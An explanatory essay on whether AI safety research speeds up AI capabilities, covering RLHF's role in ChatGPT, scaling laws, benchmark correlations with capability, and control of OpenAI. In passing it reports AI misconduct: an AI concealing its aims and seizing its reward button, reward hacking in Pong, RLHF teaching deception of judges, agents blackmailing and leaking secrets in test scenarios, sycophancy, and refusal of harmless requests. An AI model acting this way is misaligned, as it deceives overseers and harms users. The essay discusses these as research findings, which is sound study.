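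The gap narrowed once they compared definitions. Habryka was counting all AI spending by companies like Google, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree to that. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's guess was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He also worried that the race would bring in less careful companies and make regulation harder, effects not included in these estimates.

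### How much did RLHF matter to ChatGPT?

The relevant comparison is between ChatGPT and the product OpenAI could have made with the next best method. Ouyang and colleagues provide the best evidence because they tested the stages separately. The original GPT-3 did worst, careful prompting helped, imitation helped more, and RLHF did best. The contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to the imitation-only version in about 73% of direct comparisons. This makes it hard to argue that imitation alone worked nearly as well, although the contractors still preferred the imitation-only version about a quarter of the time.

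A preference rate doesn't measure whether a product will succeed. Christiano compared two later OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and saw real but modest differences. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which became hostile to some users. It had apparently been through imitation training without RLHF, and he considered it commercially unviable. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had trained it badly. One suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent terrible ones, which can badly damage a large company's reputation. The InstructGPT results don't support this on toxicity, since the imitation-only model was the least toxic, possibly because its answers were short or broken.

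Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which suggests RLHF's share was close to zero. The preference data fit an estimate in between, and the Bing case is too unclear to settle the question.

### How much earlier did RLHF arrive?

The second disputed quantity is how long companies would otherwise have taken to adopt RLHF. A rough calculation combines the two:

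added investment = ChatGPT's yearly effect × share due to RLHF × years gained

Suppose ChatGPT raised investment in AI by $10 billion a year.

| RLHF arrived earlier by | RLHF accounts for 10% of the effect | RLHF accounts for 50% of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $10 billion |

The largest figure is 20 times the smallest, and none of the four assumptions is absurd.

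An earlier arrival also increases RLHF's benefit, though. One commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work was neutral at best. He replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to get things done sooner. If RLHF reached safety researchers and companies equally early, the lead time determines the size of the net effect, and the share due to RLHF can determine whether that effect is good or bad.

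Christiano's case is stronger if the research gave safety researchers the method years early but sped up companies by only a few months. Safety researchers had the method from 2017, and on his account companies would have built it whenever it became profitable. But people from his own team at OpenAI brought the method into the company's products, which makes it harder to argue that the research didn't affect when companies adopted it.

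He also conceded that much of the follow-up research hadn't worked well with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than those methods turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models existed, so the early start was less useful than he had hoped.

Neither man quantified the benefit to safety. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, the research did net harm unless it helped safety more than one or two extra months of preparation would have. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, in which case a much smaller safety benefit would make up for it. A useful line of safety research could outweigh the harm from faster progress on either estimate,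 but many critics deny that RLHF was useful for safety.

Christiano thought a better argument against him was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models, which he considered more damaging than RLHF itself. Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, have since confirmed that OpenAI's early work on scaling up models took place within its safety team, partly because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would get it taken seriously. An OpenAI employee reportedly said that the wish to use human feedback on capable models was another reason to build them. If so, the harm could be considerably larger than anything in the table.

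### Objections before and after ChatGPT

The oldest objection, about safety, predates the 2017 paper by several years. Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained with a reward button would seem well behaved while it was weak, then learn to conceal its real aims, and finally seize control of the button. Christiano and colleagues saw a harmless version of the problem. In one test, they used simulated judgments instead of human ones and collected them all at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* without scoring any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

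The commercial objection seems to have appeared in print later. The 2021 study of helpful, honest and harmless language models had warned that its comparisons might help others raise capabilities. In an online discussion in the spring of 2022, after InstructGPT but before ChatGPT, one participant suggested that RLHF was really capabilities research, because companies would need it anyway to avoid embarrassing products, and safety researchers who developed it were helping them reach the market sooner. Another said that RLHF let any company train away the visible signs of misalignment without removing the causes. Christiano answered that companies were adopting RLHF faster than they otherwise would, and counted this as a success because their models had not previously tried to do what users wanted.

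Habryka said in 2023 that he had spent two years telling people that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial use. He remembered Christiano doubting that the effect would be large, because if it were, more companies would be working on RLHF. Habryka was recalling mostly private conversations and said he might have some details wrong.

The objection grew to its full size only after ChatGPT. The $10 billion estimate, the race between Google and Microsoft and the comparison with Bing's chatbot all date from 2023. Habryka had not foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be, and he raised his estimate of its impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

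By then people were conflating several complaints about RLHF. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, tried to separate the question of whether RLHF works as an alignment strategy from the charge that it is just capabilities research. Another post from the period, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, collects the technical objections and deliberately leaves out the research's effect on the world. More rigorous technical work followed. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons described an attempt to show mathematically how RLHF could teach a model to deceive the people who judge it, a possibility researchers had speculated about for years.

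The commercial warnings were made before ChatGPT, but too late to affect the decision to start the research. By the spring of 2022, the basic method was five years old and OpenAI had already published its InstructGPT results.

### How companies use it now

RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT. Google and Meta used it for their chatbots in 2023, and Anthropic uses variants of it. It is now one of several stages of training. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the online textbook RLHF Book, explains that developers use human preferences where there is no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. For mathematics and programming, they can use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code. These rewards need no human comparisons, so RLHF probably contributes less to the capabilities of the strongest models of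 2026 than it did to ChatGPT's. That weakens the case against refining RLHF today, but it doesn't undo the investment that ChatGPT attracted.

Few people now defend RLHF as a complete solution. The lecture treats preferences as an imperfect way to state the problem. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 papers, argues in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people need help from AI systems to judge work they can't evaluate alone. He calls the alternative, collecting a lot of human feedback and hoping that the model generalizes well, the "RLHF YOLO story". AI-assisted evaluation is close to what Christiano wanted RLHF to lead to in 2017.

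Critics' arguments now extend beyond RLHF to every current method of training a model's character. Material published with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book describes the friendly character of a model like Anthropic's Claude as a thin layer over something alien. If this view is right, RLHF had little safety benefit to offset even a few weeks of faster AI progress.

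## How can one tell whether safety research also advances capabilities?

The RLHF technique itself made models more capable, but safety research can also speed up AI in at least four other ways. A company that sees a forecast of AI progress may decide that a larger model is worth its cost. A benchmark, which scores every model on the same test, can give developers a target to compete on. Fixing a dangerous or embarrassing flaw can make a product acceptable to release. People who learn to train large models on a safety team can use the same skills to build more powerful ones.

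A test that detects one of these effects can miss the others. For example, measuring changes in a model's scores can help show whether a new technique advances capabilities, but not whether a forecast does, because a forecast doesn't change any model until someone acts on it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve if its developers make it larger or train it for longer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described experiments at OpenAI on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measured each model's loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. As long as they divided the computing power sensibly between model size and data, the loss followed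 a power law:

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

C is the amount of computing that goes into training, in petaflop/s-days (about 8.64 × 10^19 operations each), and C_c is a constant of about 310 million in the same units. The loss after one petaflop/s-day, and after ten, is therefore:

L(1) = 310,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2.66

L(10) = 31,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2.37

At a loss of 2.66, the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 14 equally likely tokens, and at 2.37, among 11. Each further tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by another 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

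Those returns look poor, but they are predictable. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of computing, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A company could therefore estimate how well a far larger model would perform before paying to train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that such small exponents make it important to allocate a budget accurately, and treats scaling laws as local empirical models that may not hold everywhere. Kaplan and his co-authors recommended using ten times the computing to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. They calculated that this would reach the same loss with 65% less computing than the usual practice of training a smaller model until it nearly stopped improving.

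The same formula helps with safety planning by giving some warning of how fast AI will advance. But Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Someone preparing defenses against AI-assisted bioweapons needs to know when a particular ability will appear, which the formula doesn't predict. A company deciding whether to build a larger model mainly needs to know that it will be better, so the forecast was arguably more useful for investment than for safety.

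According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the people who later founded Anthropic developed scaling laws, which predict how model performance improves with scale, in 2019. They then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than the biggest model in the scaling-law experiments. Because the work took place within OpenAI's safety team, it is an example of safety staff moving on to build more capable systems.

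The introduction and discussion of the 2020 paper don't mention safety, although the acknowledgments thank Christiano and Olah, among others, for comments. The evidence for a safety motive comes from later accounts. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, one of them calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that more computing would keep making models better, almost without limit, and that scale alone would not set a model's values. The people giving these accounts now run a company that sells large models and presents itself as safety-minded, so they have a reason to emphasize the safety motive. But several of them give the same account, and it fits Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF.

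There seems to be no public record of anyone objecting in 2020 that the paper would speed up AI. The safety community treated scaling laws as useful science. The Alignment Newsletter issue *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws* highlighted two later attempts, by Kaplan and others, to explain them.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum later objected, in *Just Pivot to AI*, that convincing more people of the scaling hypothesis while it was still a secret had been "extremely risky" and very unethical. The contributor also thought that scaling laws were known well before 2019, which weakens the charge. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies that had found power laws, and mention that another group released similar predictions just after they finished. Publishing the result therefore probably made it known only slightly sooner, but a team that believed it and had OpenAI's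 money to act on it was harder to replace.

People now occasionally raise this concern before the research is done. In the *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent worried that research on predicting new AI abilities would also advance dual-use capabilities, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

### Weighing safety gains against capability gains

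In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety score, such as one for detecting unfamiliar inputs (anomaly detection), and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy at recognizing ordinary images.

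Suppose an image model scores 70 on anomaly detection and recognizes 75% of ordinary images. One method raises detection to 80 without changing accuracy. Another raises detection to 82 and accuracy to 80%, but ordinary models with 80% accuracy already score 82 on detection. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first method, because any other way of making the model as accurate would have improved detection as much as the second did. They plotted real image models and found that anomaly detection tends to improve with accuracy, though some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much.

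Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities to study the safety problems of powerful systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can work on existing problems and use the better models when they arrive. Christiano's experience with debate, which had to wait for larger models, supports this argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubted that a well-meaning team could race ahead and keep its lead, and thought the money needed to try would do more good in safety research.

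The "safety-capabilities ratio" doesn't include an exchange rate between points of anomaly detection and points of accuracy. A method that improves both is therefore hard to judge, unless the capability gain alone would have improved safety at least as much. The test also covers only what a method does to a model. Applied to the scaling laws, it would catch the recipe that saves 65% of the computing, but not the effect of convincing a company to build a model 100 times larger.

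### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

Hendrycks later worked with Ren, Basart and others on *Safetywashing* (2024), which tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They studied 27 base models, which have only been through pretraining, and 26 chat models. They took scores from 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured 71% of the variation among chat models, and it served as their general capability score.

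Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no consistent relation. Here are some of the results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
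| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
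| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

In Ren and colleagues' study, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and correlations below 0.40 counted as low. More capable models scored higher on ethics knowledge, but they were also more sycophantic.

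Whether a safety measure also tracks capabilities can depend on its formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Root-mean-square calibration error, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy in chat models. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 because it also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A company can therefore improve its Brier score by training a larger model that is no better calibrated.

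Some of these tests have since become measures of capability. GPQA's creators built it for experiments on how people can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues examined it as a safety benchmark, and two years later *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure capability. Ren and colleagues also tested Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of alignment, while *PropensityBench* (2025) uses its ratings to measure general capability. Developers now compete on these tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that leaderboards encourage competition and that benchmarking has historically been tied to maximizing capability. Nobody has shown how much these tests sped up AI progress.

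### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed the earlier findings, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property. In one question from BBQ, a bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias.

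Refusal was an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so the main trade-off was between caution and usefulness.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests with the same format tend to give similar rankings, sometimes more similar than tests of the same property do. The correlations in the 2024 results may therefore partly reflect format, because many of the safety tests that tracked capability were multiple-choice, like many capability tests. But format can't explain all of them, since MT-Bench uses open-ended conversations and still correlated with capability at 0.79.

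For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the evidence is weaker and less consistent. *PropensityBench* measures how readily agents choose harmful actions, and its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability. Wang and colleagues found that more capable agents tended to do better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Across 21 models, the more capable ones also tended to blackmail and leak secrets more often in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding such behavior). That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the group was expanded to 40 models.

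Small samples are a serious problem in this research. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is still a small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.82 across 26 models could reflect a true value between about 0.6 and 0.9, and a correlation of 0.29 could reflect anything from about −0.1 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same few companies. The high correlations in the table are therefore fairly reliable, but the order of the benchmarks with correlations near zero means little.

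### What a high correlation proves

A high correlation shows that more capable models have tended to score better on a safety test, so a higher score for a company's new, larger model is weak evidence that the company did anything extra for safety. Ren and colleagues add that researchers may do more good elsewhere, since a problem that shrinks as models improve may need less of their help.

A correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability does not show that working on the safety problem speeds up capabilities. The correlation compares different models, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's test measures how one method changes one model. A researcher could improve a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to admit ignorance, which adds no general knowledge, even though scores on that benchmark correlate with capability.

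A correlation between capability and safety scores does not prove that greater capability caused the higher safety scores. A rich company can afford both a more capable model and more safety training. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.84 with scores for cultural sensitivity, but the correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average. Most of the original correlation came from differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes.

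A low correlation with capabilities doesn't guarantee that safety research is harmless either. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with capability, so by this measure it is an ideal subject for safety research. But a company that has solved jailbreaks may feel able to release a more powerful model.

A poor metric can also correlate weakly with capability while measuring little of interest. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of AI agents' behavior are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested on the headline metric. Capability correlated strongly with this score (0.76) but hardly at all with the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless (0.16). A model that calls every record harmless would get a perfect score on the second measure, so neither measure is enough by itself.

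Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior, has no comparable figures. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks, and it isn't among the safety topics that Desai and colleagues covered in 2026. Researchers could still apply the 2022 test by having one team try to improve a model with a new interpretability tool and another team try without it, then comparing the gains in honesty and in general ability. A tool that finds the cause of a lie might also find the cause of a failed calculation, in which case both honesty and general ability would rise. Without such a comparison, there are only plausible arguments for and against the claim that interpretability speeds up AI.

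### Does solving visible problems bring deployment forward?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that solving a legible safety problem mainly brings a model's release forward. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize it, and leaders are unlikely to release a model while they can see an unsolved problem. An earlier release leaves less time for illegible problems, which are too obscure or too hard for these groups to understand.

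Suppose a company won't release a model until it can stop the model from helping terrorists build bioweapons, which would take three years. Solving a second problem, which the company's leaders don't know about, would take four years. The company would then release the model one year before anyone solves the second problem. If extra researchers solve the bioweapons problem in two years instead of three, that gap grows to two years.

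Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, those obvious to decision-makers, has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. A project can also turn from helpful to harmful midway, once its subject becomes legible. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples of hidden problems, such as the likelihood that attackers will have an advantage over defenders, and whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy.

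Many replies disputed the assumption that leaders would wait. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that, in that case, his argument applies to any problems that would delay a release. This keeps the argument valid, but applying it requires knowing what a particular company would tolerate.

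A different commenter distrusted any argument that says not to improve something because other people will respond badly. Dai replied that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter saw a difference because capabilities researchers build the dangerous thing directly. They worried less about lost time than about visible progress making hidden problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

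Dai acknowledged a counterargument, which he attributed to Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem to learn how to solve a hidden one. Others pointed out that visibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem can be the best way to get leaders to notice it. One participant thought that fear of advancing capabilities had done damage by discouraging people from trying new alignment ideas, and had hardly slowed AI.

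Dai's argument would be most dangerous if people acted on it in cases where its main assumption is false. After reading the post, one reader reported caring slightly less about preventing AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. If companies would release their models whether or not anyone had solved that problem, neglecting it would leave the models more dangerous without delaying their release.

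## Can a founder or funder count on controlling an AI organization later?

Some people help an AI laboratory grow even though they expect their help to speed up AI. They reason that a few organizations will build powerful AI anyway, and that someone who takes the dangers seriously should have a say in at least one of them when they do. A funder may ask for a board seat in exchange for money. Founders may write a mission into the organization's charter, or give an independent trust the right to choose the organization's directors.

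The harm from this strategy comes before the benefit. The laboratory immediately gets money, staff and a good reputation, and uses them to build better models. The founder or funder gets to steer it years later, if at all, and by then the laboratory may depend on investors and partners who had no part in the original deal.

### Four conditions

Later control reduces risk only if four conditions hold. The formal power has to survive until the important decision comes up. Its holders have to know what the laboratory is doing. They have to be willing to use their power, even if that means a public fight or the loss of billions of dollars. And employees, investors and business partners have to comply, since a board can't train models or run data centers by itself. The probabilities multiply:

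P(control works) = P(power survives) × P(holders are informed) × P(holders are willing) × P(others comply)

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose a funder puts them at 70%, 70%, 60% and 50%:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

The chance that control works is only about 15%, even though none of these four numbers looks very low on its own. If all four were 80%, the chance would be 41%.

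Suppose that steering the laboratory at the critical moment would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that helping it grow raises the risk by 2 points.

net effect at 15% = (0.15 × 10) − 2 = −0.5 points

net effect at 41% = (0.41 × 10) − 2 = +2.1 points

The strategy breaks even at 20%, so a funder has to predict fairly accurately how people will behave in a conflict that may be ten years away.

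The formula leaves out the good a director can do without winning any conflict, such as asking awkward questions or getting a safety team funded. It also leaves out the possibility that the people in control make a bad decision and everyone complies.

### The $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in response.

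Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies or nonprofits that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such a lab could give safety researchers a place to work, make their subject respectable and influence policy if powerful AI turned out to be near.

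The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy explained that the field would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. It was right about OpenAI's importance. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with OpenAI was better than a bet on one line of research.

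Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. One director can raise these matters but can't outvote the rest of the board.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisors to judge which laboratories were leading. All four people named in the disclosure later had ties to Anthropic, where Christiano became one of the first trustees of its governing trust.

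Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year. It would consider whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two organizations agreed about the risks. At the end of the three years, it would assess more thoroughly whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become one.

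These are sensible questions, but Open Philanthropy's published reasoning doesn't discuss whether the grant might speed up AI. A reviewer could have considered this when judging whether OpenAI was a positive force, but a funder who lists it as a possible harm in advance is more likely to look for it later.

### Hoffman's case against the grant

Within weeks, the essayist Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that people had given money to reduce a danger and ended up increasing it. His argument had two branches, depending on whether OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence.

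If OpenAI was relevant, having a second leading laboratory made a race more likely. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work. Once it has a close rival, it may skip safety steps because it trusts itself more than the rival, and the rival may notice the haste and do the same. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help others who might care less about safety.

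If the research was not relevant, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was a distraction. It would draw money and talented people away from organizations working on the long-term problem and take up a good part of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four other AI safety organizations combined.

One commenter on the essay called the picture of a two-party race factually wrong. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI groups before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI had just lost a prominent researcher to Google Brain. Hoffman answered that Open Philanthropy also seemed to regard DeepMind as the only comparable laboratory, so if he was mistaken, Open Philanthropy was too.

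Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was starting but thought AlphaGo had contributed far more to it than OpenAI. He expected Asian governments to respond to the defeat of their Go champions by building supercomputers and funding research. A third commenter noted that a Korean investment program had cited AlphaGo directly.

Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, accepted that more groups are harder to coordinate, but he thought that adding a sufficiently well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He asked what Hoffman would have done if he had been in Elon Musk's position and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively. He thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than its competitors. He also conceded that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the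 time.

Events since then have favored the possibility that Hoffman considered less likely. OpenAI's research did lead toward AGI, and ChatGPT set off a race. The objection about other laboratories is still reasonable, because Google and Microsoft had the money and researchers to compete without OpenAI. Christiano's hope that good intentions would make coordination easier looks less justified, since several of the most safety-minded people at OpenAI left to found Anthropic, which added another competitor.

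Sarah Constantin, also commenting on Hoffman's essay, objected to how Open Philanthropy had made the decision. She wrote that from the outside, its largest grant ever "looks like nepotism", because it went to an organization that employed two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates. She later added that finding candidates through friends is fine as long as somebody then applies an impersonal test. She also argued that a funder who gives to the best organization can show the public what the organization did, while a funder who pays for influence can't, because the influence happens in private. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a plan to control an organization later is working, which is a general weakness of such plans.

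### What did OpenAI get in return?

Some people thought $30 million was a bargain for a seat on OpenAI's board, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was legitimacy. In his view, Open Philanthropy's support signaled to donors and researchers that OpenAI was a serious safety organization.

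One commenter saw no sign that OpenAI needed this, since it had funding, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another said they had never met anyone who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. Hoffman replied that he was thinking about newcomers a year later, who would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI alongside the other safety organizations and assume there was a consensus.

Another objection was that the backers had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million might be a substantial part of the money OpenAI actually had. This turned out to be right, as the grant equaled almost a quarter of the $130 million that had arrived by 2019. But it didn't help the grant's defenders much, because Hoffman argued that a substantial grant would enlarge an organization he believed was increasing the risk, while a trivial one would mean OpenAI was selling the seat for an endorsement.

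Hoffman's reply assumes that OpenAI was increasing the risk, which is what he and Open Philanthropy disagreed about. But it does show that a low price is no evidence of a good deal, because Open Philanthropy also lent OpenAI its reputation, which the grant figure doesn't include.

### What the seat achieved

Karnofsky discussed the grant with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he said OpenAI had also set important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He treated the grant as a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

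Others have made similarly general claims. A defender who had gone over the history with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the leadership to spend time on them. The defender cautioned that any one director's effect is hard to establish, and that legal considerations might limit what anyone could disclose. These accounts include no example of a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the thorough review it planned for the end of the grant.

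The defender was also sure that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. The likeliest difference was that it would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. A critic answered that AI research is unpredictable and that money buys more attempts. To see how this works, suppose every $1 million pays for an experiment with a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. The chance of at least one success is:

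with $100 million: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

with $130 million: 1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

With these invented numbers, the grant adds about ten percentage points. The defender thought the picture was misleading, because investors also fund laboratories based on a good story and smaller milestones.

The grant's effect on where people chose to work may have been larger than either. One supporter guessed that people motivated by effective altruism had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and that the money had hardly mattered. The supporter still thought their presence was probably good on balance, and that most of them would have worked there without the grant. But if the endorsement persuaded even a few of them, Hoffman was right to consider more than the $30 million.

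Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so anything he achieved there came while OpenAI was still fairly small. Open Philanthropy had wanted to be close to OpenAI when transformative AI arrived, but its executive director no longer had a vote on the board when commercial competition intensified.

### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders were arguing about control less than two years after starting it. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that donations wouldn't pay for enough computing power, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to have majority control, at least at first.

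Emails from that September became exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. In one, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for himself and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They reminded Musk that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email, they told Sam Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

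Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving free money to a startup. He left the board in February 2018.

The emails show that the founders' shared fear of AGI did little to help them agree on who should control it. They all wanted protection against a dictator, but they disagreed about who was likely to become one. Musk had strong leverage as a funder because OpenAI needed his money, but he still couldn't get the control he wanted.

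In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reversed its decision after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. On paper, the nonprofit's directors could do as they liked. Fortune (2026) compares them with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which belonged to the consumer goods company Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor who had assumed that no one would copy the Ben & Jerry's arrangement, told the magazine that its directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

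The people with formal power still had it and were willing to use it, but the plan failed because others didn't comply. An AI laboratory is especially vulnerable to this because much of its value lies in what its researchers know, and a rival with enough computing power can hire them all.

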